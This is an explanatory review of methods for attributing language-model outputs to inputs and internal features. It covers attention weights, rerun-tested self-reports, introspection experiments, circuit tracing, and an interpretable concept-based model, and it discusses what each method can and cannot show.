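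The weights are hard to interpret. Suppose, for example, that "dull" and "wooden" each supply a value of 2. Their weighted average is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, so the output doesn't depend on which word has the larger weight. A word with a large weight can also contribute nothing if its value is zero. For this reason, some later methods combine each weight with the size of the value it multiplies.

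Raw attention has nevertheless done quite well in some recent tests. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ranked the words in prompts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the probability of the correct next word after keeping only the top-ranked words, and again after removing those words. The scores below are the first probability minus the second, so higher is better.

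| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention from the last word | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Average attention beat Integrated Gradients on all three tasks, though only narrowly on film reviews. Like other removal tests, this one checks only how a method ranks words by importance, and it replaces removed words with zeros, which the model never encountered in training. Attention may therefore be a reasonable guide to which words to examine first, but a weight of 0.3 doesn't mean a word supplied 30 per cent of the answer.

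### Asking the model what it used

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) objects that asking a model to explain itself is circular, because the explanation comes from the process that needs checking. This objection is strong if the model's explanation is the only evidence, but weaker if someone can test the explanation by rerunning the model without the information in question.

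Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, did this with trivia questions and common misconceptions. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". The researchers ask the same question four more times without the suggestion. If the model answers "Sydney" at most once, they count the suggestion as influential. If it does so at least three times, they count the suggestion as non-influential, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway. They leave out cases where it does so twice.

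Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer relied on, or "none". Leaving out a suggestion that influenced the answer is an omission error, and naming one that had no influence is a false attribution. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50.

Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it was influential. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10 per cent. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 per cent of those cases, but also in 65 per cent of the cases where it was not influential, so users could learn very little from its statements.

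The researchers then trained four smaller models with a method called CREDIT. Each model answered thousands of questions that came with a suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search result or another AI's answer. The researchers reran the questions without that information to see whether it had influenced the answer. They rewrote only the last line of each response to match what the reruns showed, then trained the model on the corrected responses. Nobody had to label the examples by hand. The table gives the results for users' suggestions on 105 new questions.

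| Model | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Omissions, before → after | False attributions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

These figures make the task look easier than it is. A program that named the suggestion whenever the answer matched it would score between 0.76 and 0.89, mainly because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Users can already check for a match themselves. The harder test includes only answers that match the suggestion, so this rule scores 0.50. Training raised scores on this test from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.64 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. These scores are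 good evidence that the trained models' statements give users information they didn't already have.

After being trained to admit the influence in its reasoning, which users don't see, Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 for its reasoning but still only 0.50 for its final statement. Training with the correct last lines shuffled among the examples also left the final-statement score at 0.50, so the improvement with CREDIT didn't come from learning the format.

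The skill carried over only partly to kinds of information absent from the training examples. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the suggested answer appeared in a tag before the question, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 when it appeared in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). A version trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search results. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53, apparently because it had learned to name suggestions and ignore everything else.

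### What the reruns measure

Influence has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in everyday use. If a suggestion of Sydney changes the model's answer from "Melbourne" to "Canberra", the suggestion counts as non-influential. Redundancy is also a problem, because if a user and a search result supply the same answer, removing either one may change nothing, and neither will count as influential. Zhou and colleagues avoided this case by using only one piece of information, or pieces that pointed to different answers.

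Four reruns also give a noisy result when the model is unsure. Suppose the model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion and always gives it with the suggestion. By chance, the suggestion will be classed as influential 31 per cent of the time, as non-influential 31 per cent of the time, and left out otherwise. This noise may explain some of the trained models' apparent mistakes, which were more common on questions where the model was uncertain. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because people who reviewed 100 errors questioned only eight of the influence labels.

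The trained models could give accurate reports without observing their own calculations. A model might learn that when a question is obscure and its own answer matches the user's, the answer probably came from the user. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect, and users who only want an accurate statement may not care whether they do.

### Predicting the effect of a missing picture or text

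Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that accept both pictures and text. In one task, a model saw either a film's poster or its plot summary and listed the film's genres. It also stated which genres it would list if it had both. The researchers then supplied both and compared the answers.

The second input changed the typical model's answer for 70.1 per cent of films, while the models typically predicted a change for fewer than 10 per cent. This comparison is strict, because adding one genre to a list of three counts as a change. But the models also underestimated changes when finding the maximum flow through a network of pipes, a task with a single numerical answer. The second input typically changed 34.4 per cent of those answers, and the typical model predicted none of the changes.

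Each pipe problem came as a picture and as text containing the same information. When given both, models stated for 88.3 per cent of problems that either version alone would have led them to the same answer, but this was true for only 54.6 per cent. Their statements described the problems reasonably well but their own behaviour poorly, since a model may read a table of numbers correctly and misread a diagram.

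Part of the gap came from a sentence in the prompt, which told models that repeating their current answer was expected if the other input would add nothing. For two models, removing it raised the typical rate of predicted changes in the film task from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent. But across four alternative wordings, the models still underestimated the changes in 52 of 64 comparisons.

This experiment avoids a common problem with baselines. Javadov and colleagues leave the missing poster out of the prompt and don't mention it, so the model never has to process a black rectangle in its place. This works for a whole picture, but not for a patch of one.

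### Whether a model has special access to itself

If models can describe their own calculations by observing them, they should describe them better than other models can. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes the evidence as mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions such as how particular input words influenced an output. Models needed much less training data to explain themselves than to explain other models.

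Song and colleagues found that in judgements about language, a model's advantage in predicting itself came largely from similarity. Models with similar training tend to behave alike, and no model is more similar to a given model than itself. A fair test would therefore compare the model with a near copy. If the near copy predicted the model's behaviour just as well, the result could be explained without assuming that the model has special access to itself.

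Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence of special access inside the network. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. For example, a character choosing a washing machine might care a lot about noise and little about price. The training examples showed the choices but never stated the preferences. They then asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute and compared its reply with the weights implied by its choices.

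Early in training, the correlation between the model's choices and its hidden preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between the reported and actual weights was only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had started to describe its preferences accurately without being trained to do so.

To see whether the reports and the choices used the same parts of the network, the researchers added small sets of extra weights to the early and late versions, training each set on one new character. This gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but in each pair only the model built on the late version reported its preferences accurately. They then used a form of Integrated Gradients to attribute each model's choices and reports to the extra weights. The two sets of attributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate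 ones, where 1 means the same pattern.

This is promising because it doesn't require anyone to check what the reports say. But the scores for the accurate models varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If they followed a bell curve, about one accurate model in six would score below the average for inaccurate models. The measure can therefore separate groups but not judge a single model. In the main comparison, every accurate model was also built on the late version, so some of the difference could come from the extra training rather than the accuracy of the reports.

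### Following influence through the network

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes how to make attribution graphs, which show the intermediate steps between a language model's input and output. The researchers train a replacement for parts of the model that expresses those parts' calculations in terms of internal features. Unlike input features, such as words, internal features are patterns of activity inside the network, such as one that appears when a text concerns Texas.

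For one prompt, they hold the attention weights at their actual values and add error terms to cover whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. The remaining effects of internal features on one another are then simple sums. If internal feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ and connects to internal feature *t* with weight *w*ₛₜ, its direct contribution to *t* is

*a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

The graph shows the largest of these contributions as arrows leading from the input words to the output.

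*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to internal features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital and led to "Austin". A more direct route also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin". An ordinary attribution could have given "Dallas" a high score without revealing the step through Texas.

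The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it comes from a replacement model. The researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating California features in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas features affected the answer to this prompt.

But the method often fails. The researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are not a fair sample. The error terms, which nobody can interpret, can also account for an important part of the calculation.

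Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out why the model attended to "Dallas". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention through pairs of internal features, one from each of the two words involved. This makes the graph more complete, but a pair's effect depends on both features, so dividing it between the two words requires a convention, as with the product *x*₁ × *x*₂.

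Jantsch and colleagues face the same choice inside each layer. Modern transformers contain units that multiply two signals, and the method divides the credit between the signals using shares that the user sets and that must add up to 1. An attribution to input words that passes through many such units therefore depends on many of these choices.

### Baselines inside the network

An arrow of size *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ measures an internal feature's present activation against a baseline of zero, and other baselines can give different results. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5, and the next unit outputs the amount by which this exceeds 3, which is 2. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the output by 2. Setting it to its average over many texts, say 4, lowers the output by 1. Replacing it with its value from another prompt where it is also 5 changes nothing.

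In the Dallas case, suppressing Texas shows what the model does without that state, and substituting California tests whether the answer changes with the state. The substitution gives clearer evidence about the intermediate step, because an answer of "Sacramento" is hard to explain as general disruption. Atkinson and colleagues used another baseline, the network with the new character's extra weights switched off. This suited their question because the last stage of training had added only those weights.

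Redundancy and unfamiliar inputs also complicate experiments on internal features. If two groups of features can each supply "Texas", removing one may change nothing. An activation that rarely occurs alongside the network's other activations can also disrupt the output.

### Claims that match the intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about a model's internals often go beyond the evidence. They distinguish between observing an association, measuring the effect of an intervention, and claiming what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

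| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in one layer predict whether the model refuses | Information about refusal is available in that layer | The layer produces the refusal |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works the same way on new prompts |
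| Changing the activations on one harmful prompt turns an answer into a refusal | The change would have caused refusal in that case | The same change would work on other prompts |

By this standard, the California experiment shows that changing certain internal features changes the answer to a question about Dallas. It doesn't show that the model can reach the answer only through those features, or that it finds every capital this way. For language models whose weights are private, Rezaee and colleagues train a separate model to recognise which prompt sentences fit a response. They acknowledge that this is mainly evidence of association. A prompt sentence may fit the response well even if the language model would have written the same thing without it.

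Joshi and colleagues consider claims about individual cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for many questions about inputs. A researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without a particular sentence, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can reuse the same random numbers. The rerun shows what the network would have done under that particular change. Their warning applies more strongly when someone uses one rerun to identify the model's general mechanism or to divide the credit among several sentences.

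The same standard applies to self-reports. CREDIT trains a model to state, when a suggestion influenced its answer, that it would not have given that answer without the suggestion. Four reruns with random variation can show that the answer would have been unlikely without the suggestion, which is a slightly weaker claim.

### Models built for attribution

Madsen and colleagues argue that reliable attribution should be part of a model's training. For them, an attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires it to predict the effect of a change:

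|actual change in the output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error the user will accept. The second, validity, requires the change to be of a kind that the model met in training. This definition has the advantage of naming the interventions that an attribution is about. It also means that the same attribution can be faithful for one kind of change and unfaithful for another.

Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, generates text in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), filling in the hidden tokens within each block in whatever order is easiest. The researchers use the marker that stood for hidden tokens during training as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

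They write that the path from the marker to the actual word stays within states the model was trained on. That is true of the two ends but not obviously of the points between them, because the input halfway along is an average of the numbers for the marker and for a word, and training supplied only one or the other. Hiding a word and measuring the change meets the validity condition more clearly. The two methods can also disagree when words interact, so a model trained for one isn't automatically faithful for the other.

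Steerling-8B also divides each output score among concepts. Just before the output, a concept module splits the model's internal state *h* into three parts:

*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The model has about 33,000 known concepts with human-readable labels, such as topics and writing styles, and about three times as many unknown ones, which it develops itself. The last step of the calculation is linear, so the score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

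The sum would be exact for any set of concepts, because the remainder is defined as whatever they leave out. The share of the score that passes through the concepts is more informative, and training encourages a larger share by sometimes dropping the remainder. In the final version, concepts accounted for 89 per cent of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes the unknown concepts. If the known concepts contributed 1, the unknown ones 7.9 and the remainder 1.1, the figure would still be 89 per cent, although a reader could interpret only a tenth of the total.

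The division also stops one step before the output, so it doesn't show which input words activated a concept. Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability measures during training, all of which concern concepts. None measures how well attributions to input words predict the effect of hiding those words, although the researchers' own definition suggests that test.

Their experiments with concepts show why validity matters. Even a model designed around its concepts responded poorly to an unfamiliar intervention. After the first stage of training, the researchers tried to steer the model towards chosen concepts by adding each concept's direction to its internal state. About a third of the concepts never became active, however large the addition, and the quality of the text fell. The researchers thought this happened because training had not included such changes. They added a short stage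 of training on them, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

### The cost in performance

Before it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size had a mean of 57.8 and ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. After that training, it averaged 33.6 per cent on a different set of six benchmarks, while five comparable models had a mean of 45.4. The gap therefore grew from about 11 per cent of the other models' mean to 26 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the benchmarks changed.

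The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so these gaps don't measure how much the design itself lowers performance. Madsen and colleagues make a better comparison by training many smaller models with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power, and that the loss in performance doesn't grow with model size.

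That comparison leaves out the disadvantage of training models to predict hidden words, which the attributions to inputs depend on. The researchers also trained ordinary next-word models, but they measured errors differently for the two types, so the results don't show which type performs better with the same computing power.

Hiding too many words during training clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the first stage, the score fell by about a quarter from its peak as the average share of hidden words rose towards 80 per cent. The researchers then continued training from the same point in two ways. The model scored 28.0 per cent after training with about 80 per cent of the words hidden, and 41.6 per cent after training with the share varying evenly between none and all.
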